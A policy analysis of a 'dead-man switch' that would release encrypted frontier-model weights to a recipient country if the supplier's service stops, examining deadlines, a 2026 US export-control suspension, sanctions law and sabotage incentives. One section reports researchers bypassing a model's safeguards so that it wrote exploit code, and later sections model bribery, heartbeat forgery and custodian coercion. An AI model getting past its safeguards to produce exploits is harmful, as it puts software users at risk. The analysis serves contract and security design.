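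If a fallback does 80 per cent of the main model's work, the recipient loses only a fifth as much for each day of waiting, and the break-even point falls from about 270 days to about 50. These figures are illustrative, and they combine the recipient's losses from waiting with the harm from a false release, much of which falls on the supplier. But they show a trade the two could make, in which a supplier that wants a longer deadline pays for the recipient's fallback.

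### Choosing the deadline

An inquiry can start long before any release, for example after three days of silence. By the sevenfold pattern, about one outage in 190 lasts that long, so 20 outages a year would cause about one unnecessary inquiry every ten years.

Release should take much longer. The suspension in June lasted 19 days, so a 14-day deadline would have expired about five days before access returned, while a 30-day deadline would not have expired. If the order had counted as a cutoff, a switch with the 14-day deadline would have permanently released the weights over a dispute that was nearly finished. Thirty days is the better choice for a recipient with a working fallback. A recipient without one has a reasonable argument for 14, but it would do better to get a fallback than to accept the extra risk of a false trigger.

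A thirty-day deadline also has a loophole, because a supplier could stop service for 29 days, restore it for one and stop again. The contract could close it with a second limit, such as a total of 45 days of silence in any year. Ordinary faults would rarely come near that limit. Anthropic's uptime figure for its programming interface in the summer of 2026 corresponds to about two days of downtime a year, and an earlier figure, for the 90 days to 10 June (Anthropic, 2026), corresponds to about three.

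Even a 30-day deadline is shorter than the time it took to repair Tonga's cable. A 60-day deadline would cover a similar accident, but victims of a real cutoff would wait twice as long. A better rule would pause the countdown while inspectors can confirm a broken cable or a burned data centre, and restart it when the repair is finished.

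## Would a sanctions or export-control order count as a cutoff?

A 14-day deadline would have expired during the suspension of June 2026, but that alone would not have shown that a recipient should receive the weights. The service stopped because the US government chose to stop it, not because of an outage. That was a cutoff only if the access guarantee was meant to cover such orders, and the contract would have to state in advance whether it did.

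### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

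Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *America Switched Off My AI* (khanmjk, 2026) reports that a paying customer in South Africa saw the message "Model isn't available" and a suggestion that the model might not exist.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect at once. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that, unlike licence applications, the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026).

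Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick warned of that risk in the letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but the licence requirement covered foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

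### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no US order could have withdrawn.

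More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and the government did not publish its own evidence, so a switch's custodians would have had to treat the danger as unproven but possible.

### A return with conditions

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

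Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Some writers count the suspension as 18 days, ending with the withdrawal, and others as 19, ending with the return of service. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

The withdrawal had conditions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on future releases and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. A country with an access guarantee would therefore have regained its service while still at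 risk of losing it again.

The service was also different because Anthropic had added a filter. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* records complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Subscribers also objected to a plan to include Fable 5 for only half of their usage allowance and then charge for it separately. Anthropic later extended their full access to 12 July.

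### What a switch would have done

Suppose a recipient held a guarantee of access to Fable 5, the last valid heartbeat arrived on 12 June, and the contract counted any government order as a cutoff. Whether the switch triggered would have depended on the deadline and on which models the guarantee covered.

| Service guaranteed | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1 day | Release on 13 June |
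| Fable 5 | 7 days | Release on 19 June |
| Fable 5 | 14 days | Release on 26 June |
| Fable 5 | 30 days | No release, because service returned 11 days before the deadline |
| Any Anthropic model | Any | No trigger, because the other models stayed available |

With a 14-day deadline, the custodians would have published their shares on the day Commerce made its first concession. They probably would not have known a settlement was near, because the two sides negotiated in private.

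A guarantee of access to at least one Anthropic model would have avoided a release, but it would give a recipient little protection, because the supplier could withdraw its best model for years and prevent a release by keeping a much weaker one available. If the guarantee had covered only Fable 5, the supplier would have had three days between launch and suspension to encrypt the new weights, have them tested and distribute new key shares. If it had not finished, the custodians would still have held an older model, and a release could have given the recipient the weights of a model it could still use online.

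The 30-day result holds for Fable 5 but is less certain for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its international partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but according to the Atlantic Council's account of the settlement, Mythos 5 was confined to approved American organisations. If a foreign partner's access had not returned by 12 July, a 30-day switch would have triggered.

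The new filter probably would not have breached a general quality term. If Fable 5 solved 80 per cent of the recipient's test tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 60 per cent, a filter that sent one task in ten to Opus 4.8 would lower the overall score by only two points, well inside a five-point margin. A biology institute's results could fall much further, so it would want its own tasks in the test.

### Effect or intent?

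A guarantee could define a cutoff by effect, so that any order that removes the recipient's access counts, or by intent, so that only orders meant to deprive or pressure the recipient count.

Many people outside the United States feared coercion. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands spoke of a wake-up call and described frontier models as critical infrastructure. Even Reiners, who thinks the fear is overblown, writes that Washington wants to keep the option of using its dominance when convenient.

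Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the harm to allies was unintended. On this account, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity, picked export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and never seriously considered the effect abroad. Leicht argues that a government that can cut off its allies without thinking about them is hard to bargain with, and concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI.

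Under a test of intent, the June order would probably not have counted. But this would have been hard to prove before the deadline passed, because even well-informed Americans disagreed about the motive. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the aim was to punish Anthropic or whether officials were simply extreme about national security.

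Custodians in Geneva or Singapore could hardly have established a motive for the order within 14 days, because the formal record came too late. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress still had to ask Lutnick for the factual basis of the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever could restore access. Their twelve questions appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. Kessler testified in July, after service had returned, that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks.

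A test of intent also favours the wrong countries. Suppose Washington sanctioned a recipient for invading a neighbour. The order would name the country and aim to hurt it, so it would clearly pass the test, and the custodians would release the weights to an aggressor. A friendly country that lost access through an oversight would get nothing. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, so such an order is a realistic possibility.

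A test of effect is easier to apply and protects the recipient better, since a hospital loses the same service whatever the officials' reasons. The main argument against it is that governments are most likely to withdraw a model in a hurry when they think it is dangerous. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, a release would have given the recipient a copy from which it could strip the safeguards altogether. The switch would then have caused a worse version of the harm the order was meant to prevent.

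### A limited exception for recalls

The contract could make an exception for recalls, in which everyone loses the model, including users in the supplier's own country. A recall would pause the countdown for at most 30 days. The pause would end early if domestic users regained access and the recipient did not. Testers in both countries could see who had service, so nobody would need to establish a motive.

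The Atlantic Council suggests a similar limit for US law. Emergency orders against a widely used model would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence, and officials would have to give Congress a written finding within 48 hours. A guarantee could require the supplier's government to send the same finding to the custodians before any pause began.

In June, this exception would have paused a Fable 5 switch from the first day, and service would have returned for everyone before the pause ended. So even a switch with a 14-day deadline would have kept the weights locked. For Mythos 5, the pause would have ended on 26 June, when American organisations got the model back. A foreign partner's countdown would have started that day, and a 30-day deadline would have expired on 26 July.

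The June order looked like a recall partly by luck, because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners at the time. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality (HSF Kramer, 2026). With that data, it could obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners, which would be a cutoff under this rule from the first day.

The exception could leave the recipient waiting 60 days in all, if a recall used the whole pause before a 30-day deadline began. It also does not cover what to do if a model proves too dangerous for anyone to use. The contract could treat that model as retired and require the supplier to provide another of similar quality, or a refund if it has no such model.

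### Russia's missed payment

Financial markets have long used a test of effect. In a credit default swap, the seller pays the buyer if a named borrower fails to pay its debts. Under the standard terms, a missed payment counts even if the borrower was willing to pay but a law or government order prevented it from doing so.

Russia tested these terms in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 4 April it owed about $649 million on two dollar bonds, and the US Treasury stopped it from paying with money held at American banks. Russia first paid in roubles. It then sent dollars at the end of April, within the 30-day grace period, but left out about $1.9 million of interest that had built up on one bond during the delay.

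The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa ruled on 1 June that Russia had failed to pay. This committee decides for the whole swap market in its region whether a default has happened. Up to ten banks that deal in swaps and five investment firms can vote, and most major rulings need 80 per cent support. The committee had to decide whether enough money had arrived in time, not whether Russia or the sanctions were to blame.

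The supplier in June was in a similar position to a borrower that wants to pay but is not allowed to. For a recipient, the swap terms show that a contract can cover a loss caused by a third party's order without an inquiry into motive. They also show that a small shortfall can meet a low threshold. The missing interest was about 0.3 per cent of what Russia had owed on that bond, but it exceeded the contract's $1 million minimum. A strict rule suits swaps because a ruling leads to a payment of money. A guarantee that ends in the release of model weights needs a higher minimum, or a small shortfall in service could trigger the release just as a complete cutoff would.

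The buyers of insurance still had to wait for their money. On 6 June the US Treasury barred Americans from buying Russian securities, which held up the auction that sets the size of swap payments. The Treasury licensed the auction in July, and it took place on 12 September, more than three months after the ruling. Sanctions had therefore helped cause the default and then delayed the compensation. They could likewise help trigger a dead-man switch and then hold up its response, and the government might not issue a licence to let it proceed.

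### When the order also forbids the release

The June letter required a licence to export the two models, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. An order with those terms covers the weights as well as the service. A recipient would therefore lose both its access to the service and, under US law, its remedy for that loss at the same time.

The legal case for blocking the release of the weights may be stronger than the case for stopping the service. Exporting software has traditionally meant sending a copy. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and a bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access that it has not clearly had. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order went beyond the law.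 But Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay also says that access to them is probably a release of technology. A court could therefore strike down the ban on remote use but leave a ban on handing over the weights in force.

### The encrypted file and the key

US export rules are more lenient about encrypted files than about the keys that open them. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and not deliberately stored in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A supplier could therefore have a good argument that it needs no licence to place the encrypted weights with custodians in Switzerland or Japan.

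But the rule's definition of end-to-end encryption excludes any arrangement that gives a third party the means of decryption. The custodians are third parties, and any five of them can rebuild the key to the outer layer. A lawyer could argue that they lack the means of decryption because they cannot open the inner layer. The rule does not mention split keys, though, and a careful supplier would ask BIS before relying on that argument.

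The rule on keys is stricter. BIS's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* covers decryption keys and other information that opens a protected file. If transferring the software would need permission, handing over the key needs comparable permission when the person doing so knows that it will result in an unauthorised release. A later version from BIS keeps this requirement and adds provisions on software licence keys. A comparison of the regulations on JD Supra includes a further rule that anyone who uses such information to cause a release, even to themselves, also needs permission. That would cover the recipient's engineers when they opened the file.

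Knowledge matters because the switch spreads its steps over years. When the supplier distributes the key shares, it expects to keep providing service, and it can argue that it does not know of any future unauthorised release. A custodian that publishes its share after 30 days of silence, when the order has been widely reported, cannot argue this. The order comes before the release by design, so a custodian under US law would always face this problem when it had to act.

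### Custodians at home and abroad

The June letter was addressed to Anthropic, so a custodian in New York might argue that the letter did not bind it, but BIS could send the custodian its own letter the same day. A custodian abroad would be harder to stop. US rules also cover reexports and transfers within foreign countries, but American officials would need some leverage over the custodian to enforce them.

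| Custodian's location | Effect of a US order | Probable response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Publishing the share without a licence risks prosecution | Refuses |
| Neutral country | US law forbids publication, but local courts may not enforce it | Depends on its American business and on its own government |
| Recipient country | US law forbids publication, with little practical force | Publishes, perhaps on its government's orders |

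Suppose the nine custodians are split evenly among these places and a release needs five of them. If the three in the United States refuse, six remain, so the US government needs to stop only two of the three neutral custodians to block the release. A bank or university that depends on American customers, payments or research money might give in quickly, even if its own courts would never have punished it for publishing.

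Moving the American custodians abroad would make the order easier to resist, but it would also remove the custodians that the supplier trusts most to refuse a wrongful release. A possible compromise is to keep at most two in the supplier's country and spread the rest across countries that would not all follow the same foreign order. The European Union has a law that forbids companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but its list covers US measures on Cuba and Iran, not AI models. A host country that wanted custodians to perform their duties despite a foreign order would need to pass its own law.

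A government could also order the supplier to keep signing heartbeats after service had stopped. That would not keep the weights locked if the custodians also required a receipt or successful probes. But the company might face legal penalties for telling the custodians that service had stopped, which is another reason to let testers report to them directly.

The supplier's government could remove most of these problems by licensing the release when the parties sign the guarantee. But the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, so the parties could lose this protection in the same crisis that stopped the service. An act of Congress that expressly protected the release would be stronger, because officials could not cancel it by letter. Congress could still repeal the act, but it would have to do so publicly and would probably need more than 90 minutes.

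Without such a law, a switch on an American model protects the recipient far better against the company than against the US government. It could still work against the government if enough custodians were willing to defy an American order, but the government would have reason to stop any supplier from signing a contract that depended on that defiance.

A successful release might also leave the recipient short of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements, in force since 19 November, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A recipient in one of those countries could have a working key and still need a US licence to buy more of them.

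### Italy's action against ChatGPT

A recipient's own authorities can also cause a loss of service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training its models on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March, made changes the authority had asked for, and restored the service on 28 April.

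A switch would have detected no service for 28 days. If it checked only whether service had stopped, a 14-day switch would have triggered and a 30-day switch would have come within two days of triggering. Releasing the weights would have been absurd, because the country's own authorities had caused the loss of service, as in Sudan's internet shutdown.

The exclusion for such losses should cover every public authority in the recipient country, including those that its government does not control. Italy's regulator, for example, is independent, and Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, criticised its action. If the contract excluded only ministers' decisions, a government could leave the ban to a regulator and disclaim responsibility. When the recipient is a group of countries, the exclusion should apply only to the country whose regulator acted, and the others should keep their protection.

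A supplier could also abuse the exclusion. The Italian order concerned personal data, and OpenAI chose to block the whole service in response. Another supplier might break a local rule on purpose, wait for the regulator to act and then blame the recipient for the loss of service. It might also leave a market before any regulator issued an order and claim that local law forced it out. The exclusion should therefore apply only while a published order makes it unlawful to provide the service and the supplier is taking reasonable steps to comply. OpenAI would have met that condition in April 2023, because it made changes and returned within a month.

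### Suspension for the recipient's breach

The supplier may also stop service because it believes the recipient has broken the agreement, for example by letting a hostile state use its accounts or by resuming training of a frontier model after promising not to. Another possible breach is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

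If such a suspension counted as a cutoff, a recipient could get the weights by cheating and being caught. But if an accusation were enough to keep the weights locked, a supplier could accuse the recipient and end service at any time without releasing them. The conditions in Commerce's letter of 30 June are an example of what to avoid, because their detailed terms are secret and Anthropic has no right to a hearing.

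The contract should list the breaches that justify suspension and require the supplier to present its evidence when it stops service. It should also limit the suspension to what the breach requires. If three research institutes are distilling the model, the supplier can block their accounts and keep serving the hospitals. The heartbeat then continues, so the dispute does not affect the weights.

If service is completely suspended, the 30-day countdown should keep running while the parties argue. If it expires before a ruling, the custodians could hold their shares for up to another 30 days. They would keep the shares locked if the ruling went against the recipient, but publish them if the supplier lost or refused to take part. A false accusation by the supplier would then delay publication by at most 30 days, and the contract could allow only one such extension a year.

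The penalty should also fit the breach. A recipient that paid a bill late should owe interest and keep its claim to the weights. One that secretly trained a frontier model should lose that claim, because it broke the promise it gave in return for the guarantee.

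## Who would gain by silencing the heartbeat?

A dead-man switch gives people a reason to stop the heartbeat on purpose. A thief who wants a frontier model would otherwise have to break into the supplier's systems and copy a very large file unnoticed. With the switch in place, the thief could instead try to block a message of a few hundred bytes for thirty days, after which the custodians would release the model.

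Security experts already worry about states that want such models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and ranks deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the field's most important task. It also warns that no single company can handle such attackers alone, though some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security.

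### Who would want a release

The recipient has the most obvious motive, because having the weights would end its dependence on the supplier and let it train the model further. The motive is stronger if the recipient already owns enough chips to use them, or if it expects the agreement to end soon and so has little service left to lose.

Only the recipient's private key opens the inner layer of encryption, so a third state would have to steal the model from the recipient after the release. That might be easier than stealing it from the supplier. The third state might also want a release simply to set two allies against each other. A trader who had bet against the supplier's shares could profit from the news alone. An engineer at the supplier or an official at a custodian could help any of them, for money or out of loyalty.

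The supplier usually wants to keep the heartbeat going, even after a cutoff, so the custodians need receipts or probes as well as a signature. But a company and its government can want different things. Suppose export controls forbid a failing AI company to sell its weights, and the recipient secretly offers to pay for them. The company could take the money, let its signing system break down and blame an accident. The company and the recipient would both gain at the government's expense.

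### When sabotage pays

Sabotage pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

p × W > C + (q × F) + S

p is the chance that the attempt gives the saboteur usable weights, and W is the value of those weights to the saboteur. C is the cost of the attempt, q is the chance that somebody catches and punishes the saboteur, and F is the penalty. S is the value of the service the saboteur can expect to lose.

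Suppose the weights are worth $10 billion to the recipient and an attempt to silence the heartbeat has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain is $2 billion. The attempt costs $50 million, and the recipient has a 50 per cent chance of paying a $1 billion penalty. It also expects to lose service worth $1 billion. The total expected cost is $1.55 billion, which leaves the recipient with an expected net gain of $450 million. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the terms a designer could change.

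| Change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00bn | $1.55bn | Yes, by $0.45bn |
| The attempt costs twice as much | $2.00bn | $1.60bn | Yes, by $0.40bn |
| The chance of punishment rises to 75% | $2.00bn | $1.80bn | Yes, by $0.20bn |
| The penalty doubles | $2.00bn | $2.05bn | No, by $0.05bn |
| The service at risk is worth $1.5bn | $2.00bn | $2.05bn | No, by $0.05bn |
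| The deposit is an older model worth half as much | $1.00bn | $1.55bn | No, by $0.55bn |
| The chance of success falls to 5% | $0.50bn | $1.55bn | No, by $1.05bn |

Lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds helps most. Raising the cost of an attempt hardly helps, because that cost is tiny compared with the prize. An older deposit also works well, but it makes the guarantee worth less to an honest recipient. A larger penalty works only if somebody can collect it, so the recipient would have to put up the money in advance.

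Sabotage would cost a third state less, because it loses no service and never signed the contract. Suppose it also values the weights at $10 billion, spends the same $50 million and faces a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion penalty. Its expected cost is $150 million, so sabotage is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1.5 per cent, while the recipient needs more than 15.5 per cent. If the third state has a 20 per cent chance of causing a false release and then a 30 per cent chance of stealing the recipient's copy, its overall chance of success is 6 per cent, four times what it needs. Contract terms barely affect this state. The defences against it are a heartbeat that is hard to stop and a recipient that can protect what it receives.

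Bribing an insider works only if the briber gains more than it pays and the insider gets more than the penalty would take away. Li and Palanisamy (2019) make this point about bribes in *Decentralized Release of Self-emerging Data using Smart Contracts*, where they design a system that pays strangers to hold a key until a set date. With weights, the range of possible bribes is wide, because the third state in the example expects to come out $450 million ahead and an engineer might risk prison for far less.

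Li and Palanisamy propose requiring deposits from custodians and rewarding anyone who reports cheating, so that a briber can never be sure of its accomplice. They assume that the owner knows what the data is worth, and so can set a large enough deposit, and that briber and accomplice distrust each other. Neither assumption is safe here, because a model's value could jump if a war began, and an official who acts out of loyalty to a state may need no reward.

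A supplier deciding whether to fake a heartbeat after a cutoff faces a similar calculation. Suppose a release would cost it $5 billion and the fake has a 10 per cent chance of working. If exposure leads only to the release it already faced, the supplier can expect to save $500 million by faking and loses almost nothing if it is caught. The contract therefore needs a separate penalty for faking. With a 90 per cent chance of exposure, that penalty would have to exceed about $556 million to outweigh the expected saving.

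### Points of attack and their defences

A saboteur could attack five parts of the switch. Each has a standard defence, which in most cases is to use several independent elements instead of one.

| Part | What could go wrong | Standard defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's signing key | Someone disables it, or steals it to fake heartbeats | Spare keys in separate places, with two needed to sign | One team may manage every key |
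| Network path | Someone blocks or delays the messages | Independent routes, one of them by satellite | Routes may share a cable or a company |
| Clock | Someone makes the timers run fast | Several time sources, and an alarm when they disagree | The sources may copy one another |
| Monitors | Someone feeds them false readings | Testers with different owners, sites and equipment | All may rely on the same kind of test |
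| Custodians | Someone bribes or threatens them | Custodians in different jurisdictions, staff vetting and two people for every action | Governments may act together |

Spare signing keys protect against silence but can make forgery easier. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen. If any one of three keys can sign, the chance that all three fail is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3 per cent. If two of the three must sign, silence and forgery each have about a 0.03 per cent chance.

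These odds hold only if the keys fail independently, and a saboteur would look for something they share, such as one administrator who can reach them all. The saboteur could also wait for an accident and prolong its effects. If a broken cable had already silenced the heartbeat for 20 days, the saboteur would need to add only ten more, and investigators would find that the silence began with a genuine accident.

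Relying on a single monitor is especially risky. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) describes suspected tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris, whose readings alone reportedly settled bets on Polymarket. On 6 April 2026 its reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, although other sources showed different temperatures. One user who had bet heavily on a warm day made almost €30,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a user won $21,398 after another spike that month, and that meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. France's weather service filed a criminal complaint.

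Polymarket then switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, so the bets still depended on one instrument. It let the earlier payouts stand. Comparing the readings with those from two or three nearby sensors could have exposed the first spike before anyone was paid. Custodians can compare testers' results in the same way.

Posting the heartbeat on a public blockchain would not fully protect the network path, because a saboteur could bribe the operators who add blocks to leave it out. *MAD-HTLC* (Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues, 2020) studied a common contract that pays Alice if she posts a secret before a deadline, and Bob if she does not. Bob can therefore profit by bribing the operators to leave out Alice's secret. The researchers found real contracts in which a bribe of a few dollars could have won tens of thousands, including one where $2 could have yielded more than $25,000.

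A longer deadline may not raise the bribe needed to make operators block an owner's reply. Tsabary and colleagues prove that if every operator plans ahead and cares only about money, the bribe is the same for any deadline, because each operator expects the others to wait for the bribe too. Prost instead assumes that censorship costs more the longer it lasts, and accepts that it could still keep a living owner's reply from reaching the chain.

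For a thirty-day heartbeat, Prost's assumption is probably closer to the truth, because one honest operator can defeat the attack. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds, or 216,000 in thirty days. An honest operator who produces only one block in 10,000 would get about 20 chances to include the heartbeat.

Li and Palanisamy note that if a key holder destroys its key, the failure becomes apparent at the release date, but a key holder can pass on a copy undetected. Five custodians could therefore sell their shares while heartbeats still arrived every day. One defence is to divide access among insiders. In Prost's revised inheritance scheme, the keeper of a glass disc does not know where on its surface to take the measurement, because that information is in a sealed envelope, typically held by a notary. A custodian could likewise keep its share in one department's safe and the code that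 unlocks it in another's.

### Hovnanian's planned default

People have arranged a trigger for profit in the market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. In 2017, the American housebuilder Hovnanian needed to refinance its debts. The lender GSO, part of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps covering $333 million of Hovnanian's debt, according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018). GSO offered Hovnanian unusually cheap loans, and in return Hovnanian agreed to miss a payment that it could afford to make.

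Under the plan, according to findings in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), a Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's notes, and Hovnanian would skip the $1.04 million of interest due on them on 1 May 2018. The only unpaid creditor would therefore be part of the same group. The missed interest was just above the $1 million needed to trigger a swap, but far too small to put Hovnanian's other debts in default.

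The plan also included new bonds with terms so poor that they would trade well below face value, because a swap's payout depends on the borrower's cheapest bond. K&L Gates reports that some observers expected a price of 50 cents on the dollar. At that price, GSO's swaps would have paid about $167 million.

The firms that had sold the swaps would have borne the loss. One of them, the investment firm Solus, had sold protection on $260.5 million of debt and sued to stop the deal. The court refused to block it in January 2018, mainly because money could compensate Solus if it later won. That reasoning would not apply to model weights, since no payment can undo their release. A supplier might find it easier to get an injunction, but only if it reached a court before the custodians published their shares.

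Staff of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, warned in their *Statement on Manufactured Credit Events* (2018), issued on 24 April, that such defaults might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian missed the payment a week later anyway. The parties settled on 30 May. Hovnanian paid the interest, Solus dropped its lawsuit and the swaps never paid out. But Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018) reports that Hovnanian kept its cheap financing. A supplier that agreed to stage a silence could likewise insist on payment in advance and keep the money even if somebody halted the release.

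ISDA, the industry body that writes the standard swap contracts, changed the rule the next year. Under its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* (2019), a missed payment counts only if it results from, or causes, a decline in the borrower's finances. Signs of an arranged default include a deal whose essential purpose is to trigger a swap, a borrower with enough money to pay, and a missed payment that affects only the borrower's own affiliates. The change, which covers companies but not governments, took effect in January 2020, and more than 1,300 parties agreed to apply it to existing contracts, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020).

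ISDA's former chief executive had told the court that a ban on arranged defaults would require an inquiry into the borrower's intent, while the market needed a clear rule. The new rule largely avoids that inquiry by relying on the borrower's finances, which outsiders can check. But according to ISDA's guidance, it may also exclude some missed payments that nobody arranged. The equivalent rule for a switch is that the weights stay locked while users still have service. It would defeat a staged silence like the Hovnanian default unless the company also stopped the service, which would be harder to pass off as a broken signing system.

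### The rule against profiting from one's own sabotage

A guarantee should include a clause that forbids release if the recipient caused the silence or paid somebody else to cause it. Insurance needs the same principle. K&L Gates compares Hovnanian's deal to a market in which owners could destroy their insured property and collect the money. But custodians can apply the clause only if they know who caused the silence.

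Two Colorado farmers tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to defraud an insurance programme that paid out when less rain fell than usual. Like a dead-man switch, the programme was triggered when something expected failed to arrive. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado announced the farmers' sentences in February 2024, more than six years after the tampering ended, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. One farmer was sentenced to two months in prison and the other to six, and they agreed to pay over $6.5 million in all.

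Investigators in that case had damaged equipment to examine, suspects within reach and a whistleblower. Custodians might have only a faint electronic trail leading to a server in the recipient's country. The recipient's government could have ordered the attack, but criminals could also have rented the server, or a third state could have chosen it to mislead investigators. The recipient would deny responsibility, and no custodian could establish who was behind the attack in thirty days.

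The clause also gives the supplier a reason to allege sabotage after every real cutoff. As with a false accusation of breach, the supplier would gain time and risk almost nothing if the weights stayed locked during the inquiry. Worse, the supplier might disable its own signing system and plant evidence against the recipient, because proof of sabotage would end the recipient's claim to the weights.

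In other schemes, a penalty for cheating can create a new way to cheat. Tsabary and colleagues tried to stop bribery by letting blockchain operators seize the money of anyone who attempted it. *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) explains that this gave operators a reason to bribe users, because the operators could then share in the seized funds. Prost's inheritance scheme has a similar flaw. Witnesses who report a death lose their money if the owner turns out to be alive, so an owner can give an accomplice the key to an almost empty account. When the witnesses report the death, the accomplice uses the key to make the owner seem alive and collects the witnesses' money. Prost's revision does not prevent this attack.

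Placing the burden of proof on one side does not solve the problem either. ISDA's guidance lets the committee that rules on defaults presume that a missed payment is genuine unless it has information to the contrary, and does not oblige it to investigate. A wrong presumption about a swap costs somebody money, but custodians who presumed that the recipient had not silenced the heartbeat would release the weights to a careful saboteur. The switch would never work if they presumed the recipient was responsible.

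When a supplier alleges sabotage, a better rule would pause the countdown only while the recipient can use the model, or for a few days while the supplier repairs real damage. If somebody has sabotaged the heartbeat, the supplier still wants to serve the recipient and usually can, if necessary from another data centre or over another route. A supplier that has chosen a cutoff, however, cannot restore service without ending the cutoff.

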